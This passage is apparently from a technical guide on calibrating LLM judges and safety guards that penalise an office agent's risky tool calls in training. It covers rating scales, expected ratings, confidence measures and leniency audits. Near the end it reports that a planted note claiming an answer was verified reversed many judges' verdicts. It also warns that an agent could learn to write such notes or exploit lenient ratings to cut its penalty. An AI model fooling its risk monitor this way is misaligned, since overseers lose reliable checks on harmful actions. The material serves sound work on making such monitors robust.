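*PersistBench* (2026), a benchmark on chatbots' misuse of stored memories, compared a five-level rating scale with a ten-level one. Three judges rated 30 samples on each scale. All three gave the same rating to 40% of the samples on the five-level scale and 13% on the ten-level scale. Part of that drop is expected because more levels give judges more ways to disagree. The spread between judges, as a fraction of the scale's length, grew only from 0.073 to 0.088. The benchmark uses five levels for its two safety categories.

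Judges may also leave much of a scale unused. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) describes how one model may use all five levels while another, given the same instruction, answers only 3, 4 or 5. In *The Format is the Filter* (2026), Gondara, Novikova and colleagues had three judges score 15,406 chat responses in five formats. The 0–100 scale was equivalent to only 7 to 12 equally used levels. This is two to three times as many as a 1–5 scale provides, from about twenty times as many numbers.

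One reason is that models give round numbers more often. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) reports the probabilities GPT-4o assigned to ratings on a scale of 1 to 99. Multiples of five had an average probability of 0.036, compared with 0.002 for the numbers next to them.

### Words, numbers and descriptions

*LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (2025) has a rubric made for tool calls. Its five levels have names, and each name has a number, with higher numbers for safer behaviour. A developer can turn the number into a penalty between 0 and 1 by subtracting it from 3 and dividing by 3:

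| Level | Number in the rubric | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Certain No Risk | 3 | 0 |
| Possible Mild Risk | 2 | 0.33 |
| Likely Mild Risk | 1 | 0.67 |
| Possible Severe Risk | 1 | 0.67 |
| Likely Severe Risk | 0 | 1 |

Each level also has a one-sentence description, and every description except the first requires that the agent ran risky calls without asking the user for permission or confirmation. An office agent that asks before deleting the archive therefore avoids the penalty. The rubric covers all the calls in an attempt together, so a developer who wants a rating for each call would have to reword it.

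Each label's name shows how likelihood and severity combine, but converting the labels to numbers loses some of that information. In the earlier example, deleting the old log file is a likely mild risk and the $50,000 transfer is a possible severe one, yet both are scored 1 and get the same penalty. The main advantage of word labels is that a developer who disagrees with this scoring can keep the labels and change the numbers.

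*AgentTrust* (2026), which checks agents' actions before they run, also uses words for its ratings. Its judge rates the risk of a single action as none, low, medium, high or critical, and uses the same scale for data exposure, system impact, credential risk and scope creep. A separate field records how hard the action is to reverse. The prompt doesn't describe the levels, so the distinction between medium and high is left to the judge. The prompt also includes an instruction to flag only genuinely risky actions, which probably lowers the ratings.

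In that prompt's answer format, the overall level comes before the short explanation and the ratings on the separate dimensions. A language model generates text in order, so it has already chosen the level when it writes the explanation. Putting the explanation first would let it inform the rating. The format also includes a verbalized confidence between 0 and 1, which is separate from the risk level and needs its own calibration check.

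Descriptions help most when they refer to facts that the judge can look up. It is easier to judge whether a call only reads data than whether its risk is "low". In the five-level scale from *Risk-Aware Reranking for Agentic Tool Retrieval*, level 1 is for read-only tools, level 3 for access to sensitive data or lasting changes, and level 5 for large-scale harm, system intrusion or severe loss of privacy. Three models rate each tool on this scale, and a person reviews any tool whose ratings differ by two levels or more.

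A developer can also ask the judge several narrower questions. *SafeToolBench* (Xia, Wang et al., 2025) scores nine aspects of a planned tool call and adds up the scores. Three concern the tool itself, such as whether its operation is reversible, four concern the user's instruction, and two concern how the instruction and the call fit together. The developer can have the judge rate the tools once and store the results, which saves money during training. A sum of nine scores also takes more distinct values than a single rating. However, it gives the urgency of an instruction the same weight as the reversibility of an operation, unless the developer sets other weights.

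*AgentBoundary* (2026) rates agents' tool calls from 0 to 3 and reports that its judge's rating was within one level of a human annotator's in 96.7% of comparisons. This is weak evidence of agreement, because a judge that always answered 1 would be within one level unless the human answered 3. An error of one level is also large for a penalty, since it is a third of the whole range.

The benchmark's figures for human annotators are more revealing. Four people each rated the same 100 families of test cases. Their risk ratings matched exactly in 91.5% of comparisons and came within one level in 91.7%, so when they disagreed, they nearly always differed by two levels or more. In those cases they were probably disagreeing about whether the call was dangerous at all. (For helpfulness, exact agreement was only 49.6%.)

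In *Chain of Risk* (2026), two models and three people rated 80 samples of models' written reasoning and final responses for severity, on a scale from 1 to 5. On reasoning, model and human ratings matched exactly in 84.7% of comparisons, while ratings from two humans matched in 80.9%. On final responses, model and human ratings matched in 86.7%. Models can therefore rate severity about as consistently as people do, at least on text like this. Tool calls may be harder to rate, because their harm often depends on the state of the files and accounts they act on.

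### Ratings that vary, crowd and tie

A judge's rating can vary even with a fixed prompt, because a language model normally draws each token at random according to its probabilities. The developer can instead make it take the most likely token every time (greedy decoding). *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025) measured how much ratings vary under random sampling. It used 5,000 prompts from a preference dataset, each with a preferred and a rejected response. Twelve judges, three of them models trained for judging, rated the quality of every response on scales of 1–5 and 1–10. Each judge rated each response ten times at a temperature of 0.7, which gives moderate randomness.

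Qwen2.5 70B and Selene 70B were the most consistent judges, with 70% to 80% of ratings matching the judge's own most common rating for a given response. For Llama 8B and Prometheus 7B, only 40% to 50% matched. Greedy decoding would remove this variation.

A prompted judge's ratings can crowd together near the top of the scale. On a 1–10 scale, preferred responses nearly always scored high, often above 8, but Qwen2.5 70B and Selene also gave rejected responses an average between 7 and 8. Girrbach and colleagues explain that most responses seem good when the judge has nothing to compare them with.

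Crowding leads to ties, which the study measures with two kinds of agreement. The standard is a set of preferences from GPT-4. Strict agreement requires the preferred response to get the higher rating, and lenient agreement also accepts a tie. For Llama 70B on the 1–5 scale, strict agreement was 50.1% and lenient agreement 92.6%. The difference, 42.5%, is the share of tied pairs, and the remaining 7.4% were in the wrong order. The same subtraction for three of the judges gives:

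| Judge | Scale | Right order | Tied | Wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 1–5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% |
| Llama 70B | 1–10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 1–5 | 37.1% | 51.4% | 11.5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 1–10 | 49.8% | 27.9% | 22.3% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1–5 | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1–10 | 34.3% | 33.8% | 31.9% |

The longer scale reduced ties for all three, but the extra distinctions were often wrong. For InternLM, the share of ties fell by 35 points. About 17 of those points went to the right order and 18 to the wrong one, so the judge did no better than a coin toss. For Llama 70B, 11 of 15 points went to the right order. A weak judge on a long scale can therefore produce noise that looks like detail. (The ten-level prompt in the paper's appendix describes ten levels but asks for a number from 1 to 5, which may have added some confusion.)

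These findings are about ratings of quality, and only some should carry over to risk. A risk judge will also show some random variation and ties, because both arise from reducing the judge's probabilities to one whole number. Its ratings may well crowd at a different part of the scale, probably at 1 and 2, since most of an agent's calls are harmless. That crowding alone wouldn't show that the ratings are too low. The rate of ties could also differ, because two good answers to a chat prompt are hard to tell apart, while two attempts at freeing disk space may differ clearly in risk if one deletes the archive and the other deletes only temporary files. If two such attempts get the same rating, the penalty cannot favour the careful one.

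### The expected rating

If a developer has access to the judge's token probabilities, there is a better option than the rating it writes. At the position where the rating goes, the judge has a probability for every number on the scale. The expected rating is their weighted average:

E = Σ_k k · p(k)

Here p(k) is the probability of rating k, divided by the total probability of all valid ratings so that the values sum to 1. The calculation is similar to the one for a guard classifier, but with five labels instead of two.

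Suppose the office agent makes two calls. The first renames a shared folder, and the second deletes a folder of old exports that may or may not have a backup. The judge's probabilities (invented here) are:

| Call | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Most likely rating | Expected rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rename a shared folder | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 2 | 2.1 |
| Delete old exports | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 2 | 2.8 |

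With greedy decoding, both calls get a 2, which is a penalty of 0.25 on a scale where 1 becomes 0 and 5 becomes 1. With expected ratings, the deletion gets a penalty of 0.45 and the other call 0.275, because the judge assigns a 30% probability to rating the deletion 4 or 5. In a real example from *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025), a judge gave a travel blog post a 3 with probability 0.62 and a 4 with probability 0.38, so the most likely rating is 3 and the expected rating is 3.38.

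The average treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5. It is also 3 both when the judge puts all its probability on 3 and when the probability is split evenly between 1 and 5.

Wang, Zhang and Choi tested a cautious variant that accounts for the second problem. For quality ratings, it lowers the average by a measure of how far the rating might fall below it. On a risk scale, the equivalent would raise the average by a measure of how far the rating might exceed it, giving about 2.6 for the renaming and 3.6 for the deletion. In their tests, the cautious variant was slightly more accurate than the plain average, for instance 79.9% against 79.3% for Llama-3.1-8B on RewardBench. As a penalty, it would also increase with the judge's uncertainty, which may make the agent avoid unfamiliar but harmless calls.

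### Evidence for the expected rating

Wang, Zhang and Choi also compared the mean rating with the most likely rating (the mode). Four judges had to identify the better of two chat responses, with one point for a right answer and half a point for a tie. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases, which varied by judge, prompt format, dataset and whether the prompt included reasoning. In many of these cases the judge saw both responses at once, but a risk rating is closer to rating one response at a time without reasoning. In that setting, using the mean instead of the mode raised accuracy on RewardBench from 84.0% to 88.0% for GPT-4o and from 72.2% to 79.3% for Llama-3.1-8B. The gains were smaller on the benchmark's safety questions, at 1.2 and 2.6 points.

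Nearly all of the mean's improvement over the mode came from pairs where the mode tied. On a scale of 1 to 9, the mode tied in 17% of the RewardBench pairs for GPT-4o and 35% for Llama, and the mean was right in 72% and 69% of those ties. The two methods did about equally well on the other pairs. Using 99 levels instead of 9 was a poor substitute for taking the mean, since it raised GPT-4o's tie rate to 20% and lowered Llama's to 24%.

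*TrustJudge* measures how often a judge's separate ratings of two responses conflict with its verdict when it compares them directly. With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, the conflict rate fell from 23.32% with written five-point ratings to 14.89% with the paper's method, which uses an expected rating on a finer scale. A simpler expected score reduced it to 15.77%, so the averaging accounts for most of the reduction.

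This measure favours expected ratings because it counts a pair as a conflict when the two ratings tie but the direct comparison has a winner. Even breaking such ties at random would remove about half of these conflicts. The benefit was much smaller against reference scores that people had verified. On the five-point scale, the new method came closer to the reference than the written rating in only 51.77% of cases for the same judge. The paper's formula also exponentiates the probabilities before normalizing them. Taken literally, it would turn a rating of 1 given with complete certainty on a five-point scale into 2.49 and penalize every harmless call. Dividing the probabilities by their sum instead avoids this.

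In the test most like a training group, Girrbach and colleagues ranked the responses of 22 models to each of 1,000 prompts and compared the rankings with those of GPT-5-Mini. Expected ratings gave a rank correlation of 0.45 for Llama 70B and 0.48 for Selene, compared with 0.30 and 0.40 for written ratings on the ten-point scale. For Qwen3 14B, written ratings gave 0.40 but expected ratings gave −0.15, which means they weakly tended to reverse GPT-5-Mini's order.

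The paper attributes this to poorly calibrated token probabilities, but the cause may be simpler. Qwen models split numbers into single digits, so an answer of 10 starts with the token "1", and the calculation may count it as a 1. A scale that ends at 5 or 9 avoids this problem. The two kinds of rating also differed in more than how they were obtained, because only the written ratings followed a paragraph of feedback.

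Girrbach and colleagues also asked the judge whether a response was good and used the probability of "yes" as the rating. These probabilities were mostly close to 0 or 1, like a saturated guard's. They ordered pairs of responses about as well as written ratings did but correlated less well with graded scores. When a model's output probabilities were unreliable, a small classifier trained on its internal activations worked better, raising Qwen3 14B's rank correlation to 0.46.

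### Reasoning before the rating

Developers often ask a judge to write an explanation before its rating, hoping for a better answer. Wang, Zhang and Choi found that this narrows the distribution of ratings. On RewardBench, it reduced the average standard deviation of GPT-4o's ratings from about 0.8 to 0.3 levels on the nine-point scale, and that of Llama-3.1-8B's ratings from 0.8 to 0.5. The explanation largely determines the rating, as it does for a guard that reasons first, so the expected rating is close to the most likely one.

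When the judges rated one response at a time, leaving out the explanation raised the accuracy of the mean by 6.5 points on average and that of the mode by 1.4. Most of the gain came from the three small judges. For GPT-4o, the accuracy of the mean rose by only 0.6 points, and on safety questions it was 0.6 points higher with an explanation. The study used brief explanations and a single prompt for each format, so it is weak evidence about current models that reason at length. Judging a tool call may also take more reasoning than judging a chat response, for instance when the judge has to work out from earlier results whether a folder has a backup.

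*TrustJudge* includes one reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Its ratings conflicted with its direct comparisons in 58.75% of cases, compared with 29.73% for Llama-3.1-8B. The paper suggests that training on mathematics damaged the model's ability to judge. The result is a reason to test a reasoning model before using it as a judge, but one small model from early 2025 is weak evidence about reasoning models in general.

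### When the judge returns only text

Some hosted models, including some reasoning models, don't provide token probabilities. Others provide them only for the most likely tokens. *TrustJudge* used the top 20 tokens at each position, which covers a five-point scale but may miss some ratings on a 100-point scale.

Without probabilities, a developer can estimate the expected rating by averaging several sampled ratings. With one sample for each of the two calls above, the deletion would correctly rank above the renaming 50% of the time, tie with it 37.5% of the time, and rank below it 12.5% of the time. With ten samples each, the averages would be in the right order about 97% of the time. If the judge reasons before rating, averaging also recovers some of the uncertainty that is lost with a single explanation, as it does for a guard.

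The number of ratings grows quickly. In a training run with 76,800 attempts and five calls per attempt, the judge rates 384,000 calls, and ten samples per call make 3.84 million ratings. Some services process the prompt once and return several answers, but the judge still has to write new reasoning for each sample. Taking one or two samples of every call, and more only where they disagree, requires fewer ratings but misses calls that the judge consistently gets wrong.

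It is not yet clear whether finer ratings improve training. *TrustJudge* used ratings to choose training pairs for chat models. For Llama-3.1-8B, expected ratings on a 100-point scale gave a win rate of 24.2% on a standard chat benchmark, against 20.9% for written five-point ratings. Gondara and colleagues fine-tuned 66 models on data that judges had selected in different formats. With yes/no verdicts, the top score was tied for 77% to 78% of prompts, so most selections were random. The selected data still beat randomly chosen data, but the researchers detected no difference between the formats. Ties may affect an agent's penalty more than they affect data selection, because each rating enters the reward directly.

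## Comparing calibration on the same items

WildGuard had an average ECE of 0.144 on the user prompts that Liu and colleagues tested, but 0.092 on a later benchmark. The two collections differ in difficulty, in the definition of harmful used for labeling, and in how many items are harmful. A gap of 0.05 between a guard in one study and a prompted judge in another could therefore come from the test items alone. To find out which is better calibrated, a developer has to test both on the same items and labels and obtain their scores in comparable ways.

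### What has to match

Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, show that testing confidence measures on different items can hide a difference in their calibration. They measured how confident five small Qwen2.5 models were in their answers to factual and mathematical questions, using the confidence the model stated in words, the output of a classifier trained on the model's internal activations, and the agreement among ten sampled answers. Some questions lacked one or more of these measures. With each measure tested on its own set of questions, the ECEs were 0.036, 0.037 and 0.043, too close to tell apart. On the 842 questions that had all three measures, the ECEs were 0.037, 0.050 and 0.070.

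The labels matter because each guard was trained on a particular definition of harm. The policy for Google's ShieldGemma covers only four types of harm, so a test with broader labels counts some of its "safe" verdicts as errors even when they follow the policy. A developer who wants to penalize all the harms in the test should also count those verdicts as errors. But if a judge is prompted with the developer's definition and tested against different labels from the guard's, the two ECEs measure different things.

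How the score is read matters as much. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) computed the token probability of fixed answers from five open models in several contexts. The average probability was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. In 8 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, switching between these two contexts reversed whether the token probability or the model's stated confidence had the lower ECE. A correction fitted in one context also did not transfer to the other. For a risk penalty, the developer should therefore read the judge's probabilities under the exact prompt that training will use.

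### Guards and general models on Safety-Flag

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compared six general models with four guards on the same items. The items, none of which is a tool call, come from seven public benchmarks: BeaverTails (prompts with responses), XSTest (harmless prompts that sound dangerous, and harmful counterparts), Ethics (descriptions of everyday actions), WildGuard and Aegis (prompts to chatbots, some of them adversarial), ToxiChat (offensive dialogue) and ToxiGen (statements about social groups). Hu took 198 to 200 items from each benchmark, about half of them harmful, and mapped the labels to "flag" or "do not flag".

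To check the mapping, Hu had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 relabel 150 items. Their chance-corrected agreement with the mapped labels was 0.89 and 0.87. On the 25 items from Aegis it was only 0.68 and 0.61, although the two models agreed with each other at 0.91. This suggests some of the Aegis labels are wrong or follow a different standard, and a judge that disagrees with a wrong label looks miscalibrated.

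The general models answered with a letter, A for "flag" or B for "do not flag", and Hu computed their confidence from the probabilities of the two letters. For the guards, Hu used the probabilities of their own label tokens, such as "safe" and "unsafe". The guard comparison leaves out Ethics, because content guards don't cover moral judgments. Averages over the other six benchmarks were:

| Judge | False alarms | Misses | ECE |
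|---|---|---|---|
| General models, average | 32.9% | 18.2% | 0.205 |
| Aegis 7B | 18.7% | 16.7% | 0.076 |
| WildGuard 7B | 13.1% | 10.9% | 0.092 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.8% | 34.5% | 0.155 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 3.8% | 50.2% | 0.178 |

All four guards had fewer false alarms and a lower ECE than the average general model. Aegis and WildGuard were trained on data that overlaps the benchmarks of the same names, so Hu also averaged the guards' ECE without the overlapping results and got 0.13, still well below 0.205. Misses matter more for a penalty, however. ShieldGemma missed half of the harmful items, and an agent trained with such a guard would be penalized little for half of its harmful behaviour.

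Llama-3.1-8B, which flagged 85% of the harmless items, also raises the general models' average ECE considerably. The other five average about 0.17 in Hu's per-benchmark results, close to ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 3. Qwen2.5-32B, the largest of the five, averaged 0.14, better than both guards. The evidence that training a guard improves calibration therefore comes mainly from Aegis and WildGuard.

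A prompted judge's answers can also depend on which letter stands for which option, which affects any such comparison. When Hu swapped the letters assigned to "flag" and "do not flag", Llama's false alarms on XSTest fell from 97% to 33%, and Gemma's misses on Ethics rose from 6% to 46%. A developer can average the probabilities over both letter assignments, but this requires a second call.

### Stated confidence against token probability

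Besides choosing a letter, each general model stated its confidence on a scale of 1 to 10, which Hu rescaled to between 0 and 1. One might expect this verbalized confidence to be worse calibrated than the token probabilities, but its ECE was lower for all six models:

| Model | Misses | ECE, token | ECE, token after temperature scaling | ECE, stated | AURC, token | AURC, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
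| Qwen2.5-32B | 8.7% | 0.126 | 0.038 | 0.088 | 0.048 | 0.067 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.5% | 0.168 | 0.037 | 0.105 | 0.082 | 0.097 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26.1% | 0.195 | 0.051 | 0.086 | 0.096 | 0.102 |
| Mistral-7B | 10.2% | 0.197 | 0.035 | 0.166 | 0.137 | 0.152 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 54.1% | 0.127 | 0.048 | 0.040 | 0.246 | 0.305 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.7% | 0.368 | 0.118 | 0.189 | 0.300 | 0.329 |

The AURC columns show how well confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones. AURC (area under the risk-coverage curve) is the average of the error rates among the most confident 1% of verdicts, the most confident 2%, and so on up to 100%. Lower is better, and a random order gives the model's overall error rate. By this measure, stated confidence was worse for every model. OLMo's stated confidence had the lowest ECE of the six, 0.040, but its AURC of 0.305 was hardly better than the 0.322 of a random order.

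An invented example shows how a coarse score can achieve this. A judge gives 100 verdicts, of which 75 are correct, and states a confidence of 8 out of 10 every time. Its token probabilities separate the verdicts into two groups:

| Verdicts | Correct | Stated confidence | Token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 54 (90%) | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| 40 | 21 (52.5%) | 0.80 | 0.85 |

The stated confidence of 0.80 has an ECE of 0.05 because it is close to the overall accuracy of 0.75. The token probabilities have an ECE of 0.18 because both values are too high. But only the token probabilities separate out the 40 verdicts that contain 19 of the 25 errors. Scorer B in the earlier six-call example, which gave every call 0.5, was the extreme case.

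To weigh calibration against separation, one can split the Brier score into three parts:

Brier = Σ_b (n_b / N)(s_b − o_b)² − Σ_b (n_b / N)(o_b − o)² + o(1 − o)

Here s_b is the score in bin b, o_b is the share of correct verdicts in that bin, and o is the overall share. The first term is the calibration error, the second is the resolution, which grows as the bins differ more in accuracy, and the third depends only on the items. In the example, the stated confidence gets 0.0025 − 0 + 0.1875 = 0.190, and the token probabilities get 0.047 − 0.034 + 0.1875 = 0.201, which is slightly worse. Mapping 0.99 to 0.90 and 0.85 to 0.525 removes the token probabilities' calibration error and lowers their total to 0.154. The best correction for the stated confidence lowers its total only to 0.1875, because no correction can separate 100 items with identical scores.

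In Ghosh and colleagues' matched test, stated confidence had the lowest ECE, but its resolution was about half that of agreement among samples (0.032 against 0.064), so its Brier score was worse (0.171 against 0.147). In nine of the ten combinations of model and question set, stated confidence never rose above 0.50 after calibration. Only 28% of the answers were correct, so scores that stay low have a small calibration error even if they hardly distinguish one answer from another.

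The general models' token probabilities were easy to correct. Their average confidence was 94%, but their average accuracy was 74%. Hu fitted one temperature per model on half of the items, tested it on the other half, and repeated this over 20 random splits. The fitted temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0 and cut ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0, to below the ECE of the stated confidence for every model except OLMo. This comparison favours the token probabilities, because both halves come from the same benchmarks and Hu fitted no correction to the stated confidence. Llama's ECE was still 0.118 after scaling, because temperature scaling can't undo its false alarms. A very high temperature would have lowered it to about 0.04 by pushing every probability to 0.5, close to Llama's accuracy of 54%, but would have made the scores useless as a penalty.

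Stated confidence sometimes has a higher ECE than token probabilities. In Kim and Kang's question-answering tests, its ECE averaged 0.433, compared with 0.308 for token probabilities read under the prompt that produced the answer. The token probabilities also ranked right answers above wrong ones more reliably, with an AUROC of 0.757 against 0.702, which agrees with Hu's result. Stated confidence also depends heavily on how the request is worded. When Ghosh and colleagues asked for a number from 0 to 100, 87% of the replies were 90 or higher, and these numbers barely correlated (0.13) with the same models' choices among five verbal labels.

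Scores used as an agent's penalty usually lack resolution more than calibration. If a judge states a confidence of 8 out of 10 for nearly every verdict, the probability of harm is almost always 0.8 for calls it flags and 0.2 for calls it doesn't, so the penalty is in effect a yes/no verdict. Where token probabilities are available, correcting their calibration is better than using the judge's stated confidence.

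Hu also computed ECE separately for harmful and harmless items. OLMo was confidently lenient, with an ECE of 0.310 on harmful items and 0.063 on harmless ones. Llama was confidently harsh, with an ECE of 0.030 on harmful items and 0.730 on harmless ones. OLMo would have looked like one of the best judges in the comparison based on its overall ECE of 0.127 alone.

### Decision models against frontier judges

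All the general models in Hu's main comparison are open models from 2024 or earlier with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Among the few others Hu added for reference, GPT-4.1-mini had an ECE of 0.146 and missed 24.9% of the harmful items, and GPT-5.4-mini missed 19.4%. OpenAI hides GPT-5.4-mini's token probabilities, so its token ECE is unknown.

*To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) tested much newer judges: 14 decision models, Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 with reasoning, and GPT-5.6 with and without reasoning. Each judge picked the better of two chat responses. The decision models returned a probability for each option, while the Claude and GPT judges wrote a verdict and a probability without an explanation. The table shows selected results, ordered by ECE. JudgeBench is a set of 350 pairs in which one response is objectively correct.

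| Judge | ECE | Accuracy on JudgeBench | Verdicts reversed by a planted note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.14 | 0.019 | 82.3% | 23.3% |
| DReX-Max | 0.024 | 83.7% | 0.0% |
| d1-ultra | 0.030 | 84.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.6 with reasoning | 0.038 | 93.1% | 1.1% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.056 | 70.1% | 2.3% |
| Kev-4B | 0.058 | 66.6% | 32.2% |
| Mercury-Decide | 0.067 | 79.7% | 49.0% |
| GPT-5.6 without reasoning | 0.075 | 84.4% | 2.3% |
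| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.087 | 94.7% | 0.4% |
| Clef | 0.132 | 76.0% | 17.7% |

ECE ranged from 0.019 to 0.132 across the 14 decision models and from 0.038 to 0.087 across the prompted judges. Four decision models (Jev, DReX-Max, d1-ultra and d1) were better calibrated than every prompted judge, and four were worse than all of them. Training a model to return probabilities can produce good calibration, but developers can't assume that any particular product is well calibrated. Among the prompted judges, Opus was the most accurate but the worst calibrated.

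The comparison has two limitations. The prompted judges' probabilities are verbalized, and their token probabilities might have been better or worse calibrated. Subramanian also gives no results for the two reasoning judges on MT-Bench and RM-Bench, two of the sets of pairs, so their ECEs probably cover fewer items than the others. These missing results don't affect the lead of the best decision models over Haiku and over GPT-5.6 without reasoning.

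Kev-4B allows a cleaner test of what training adds because its base model is public. Subramanian ran the base model through the same interface and read its token probabilities. The base model's ECE was 0.204, compared with 0.058 for Kev-4B. The larger Kev-9B was less well calibrated than Kev-4B, with an ECE of 0.098.

*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao et al., 2026) compared an earlier version of Jev with GPT-6 and other judges on the same items. Like Jev, the language-model judges had to return a verdict and a probability for each option. When choosing between two responses, Jev gave a confidence of at least 0.9 in 12–21% of its errors, compared with 25–41% for GPT-6. The paper also found that Jev's confidence was less useful for detecting its errors when the wrong response was the more elaborately written one, with an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.84 for pairs in the same style.

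It is uncertain how far these results apply to risk scores. Choosing the better of two responses differs from rating how harmful one call is, and a developer who wants levels of risk would use the decision models' ordinal questions instead. According to Subramanian, TypeSafe itself describes the levels that Jev returns for such questions as weakly calibrated. Prompted judges also produce many ties on short scales. When they rated 16 responses to the same prompt from 1 to 6, on average 10 to 15 of the responses shared the top score, compared with 2 to 4 on a scale of 1 to 100.

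The test set closest to the office agent's work contains 292 recorded attempts by web agents, labelled by experts for success, needless repetition and unintended side effects. All the judges did poorly on side effects, with F1 scores between 27% and 34% for the prompted judges and between 6.5% and 35.3% for the decision models. Kev-4B never gave a side effect a probability above 0.425, so at a threshold of 0.5 it would have missed every one. Only 19 of the attempts had side effects, too few to rank the judges or to measure their calibration on harm.

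The last column of the table shows how often text aimed at the judge reversed a correct verdict. Subramanian appended a note to the incorrect response claiming that someone had verified it. Jev had the lowest ECE but still changed 23.3% of its correct verdicts. An ECE measured on ordinary text doesn't cover such cases, and an agent in training may learn to write notes like this if doing so lowers its penalty.

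### Running the comparison on one's own tool calls

A developer who has to choose between a guard and a prompted judge for the office agent can compare them directly:

1. Write down what counts as harm, and collect about 1,200 calls from the agent's own environment, each with the context that the judges will see during training. Have people label them, with two people on at least part of the set. Use 200 calls to fit corrections and 1,000 for the test, and keep all calls from one task on the same side. With ten bins and evenly spread scores, a perfectly calibrated judge would show an ECE of about 0.07 on 200 test calls through chance alone, and about 0.03 on 1,000. Hu's ranking of models by ECE was also less stable on smaller samples than the ranking by F1.

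2. Make about half of the calls harmful. If 2% of the agent's calls are harmful, 1,000 random calls contain only about 20 harmful ones. Don't use one judge's flags to find them, because the harmful calls it misses would then never enter the test. Then compute the results again for the natural rate, by giving each harmful call a weight of 0.02/0.5 = 0.04 and each harmless call a weight of 0.98/0.5 = 1.96. This can change the choice. If misses and false alarms cost the same, Hu's error rates make Qwen2.5-32B much better than OLMo on balanced items (14% wrong verdicts against 32%), but worse when 5% of items are harmful (18% against 12%).

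3. Run both judges with the prompts that training will use, and convert their outputs to a probability of harm. For the guard, fit Platt scaling on the 200 calls. For the prompted judge, replace each rating with the share of harmful calls among those that received it, or apply Platt scaling to the expected rating if some ratings are rare.

4. On the test calls, compute the ECE, the Brier score and the AUROC, and list the gap in each bin with its sign to reveal leniency. Compute the ECE for harmful and harmless calls separately on the balanced set only. At a natural base rate, this measure is misleading even for a perfect score. Suppose 900 calls score 0.1 and 100 score 0.9, and the scores are exactly right. Then 180 calls are harmful, and the judge catches 90 of them with a confidence of 0.9 throughout, so the ECE on harmful calls is 0.4. Calzone, a package in the FDA's *Catalog of Regulatory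 Science Tools to Help Assess New Medical Devices*, computes calibration metrics that its developers have tested on simulated data.

5. Put a confidence interval on the difference between the judges. Draw tasks at random with replacement until the sample is as large as the original, compute both ECEs on it, and subtract one from the other. Repeat this 2,000 times and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the differences. Drawing whole tasks matters because calls from the same task resemble each other, and Li and colleagues grouped their items by source question in *JEV-as-a-Judge* for the same reason. If the range includes zero, the test hasn't shown which judge is better calibrated, and the AUROC and the leniency on harmful calls are better grounds for choosing.

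## Checking whether leniency gathers at particular ratings

A prompted judge can be nearly right on average and still be far too lenient at one rating. A developer can look for this by comparing, at each rating, how often the calls turn out harmful with the risk that the penalty assumes:

leniency at rating k = (share of calls rated k that are harmful) − (risk assumed for rating k)

A positive value means the penalty at that rating is too small. The developer has to choose the assumed risk, because an ordered scale ranks a 3 above a 2 but doesn't assign a probability to either.

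### An audit of 1,000 tool calls

Suppose a prompted judge rates 1,000 of the office agent's calls from 1 to 5, and people label the same calls as harmful or harmless. The developer has assigned the five ratings assumed risks spaced evenly from 0 to 1. In this invented audit, the last column shows the missing penalty at λ = 1, which is the leniency multiplied by the number of calls.

| Rating | Calls | Harmful | Observed rate | Assumed risk | Leniency | Missing penalty |
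|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 10 | 0.02 | 0 | +0.02 | 10 |
| 2 | 300 | 120 | 0.40 | 0.25 | +0.15 | 45 |
| 3 | 120 | 60 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 50 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.75 | +0.05 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 30 | 29 | 0.97 | 1 | −0.03 | −1 |

The penalties add up to 202.5, but 259 calls are harmful, and rating 2 accounts for 45 of the 56.5 shortfall. The expected calibration error is only 0.059, so a developer who looked at nothing else would probably accept this judge. The agent could still exploit the low penalty at rating 2. If a shortcut adds 0.3 to the task reward and the judge rates it 2, the agent gains 0.05 after the assumed penalty of 0.25, but it would lose 0.10 if the penalty matched the observed rate of 0.40.

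The same judge looks harsh if the assumed risks are instead each rating divided by 5, which gives 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. The penalties then add up to 362, well above the 259 harmful calls. Most of the excess comes from the 500 calls rated 1, which receive a penalty of 0.2 each although only 2% of them are harmful. The judge is also no longer lenient at rating 2. A claim that a judge is lenient at some rating therefore means little unless it specifies how ratings were converted to risks.

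### Replacing the assumed risks

The obvious fix is to use the observed rates (0.02, 0.40, 0.50, 0.80 and 0.97) as the penalties. This changes how much the agent gains by moving between ratings. Going from a 1 to a 2 used to raise the penalty by 0.25 and now raises it by 0.38, while going from a 2 to a 3 now raises it by only 0.10.

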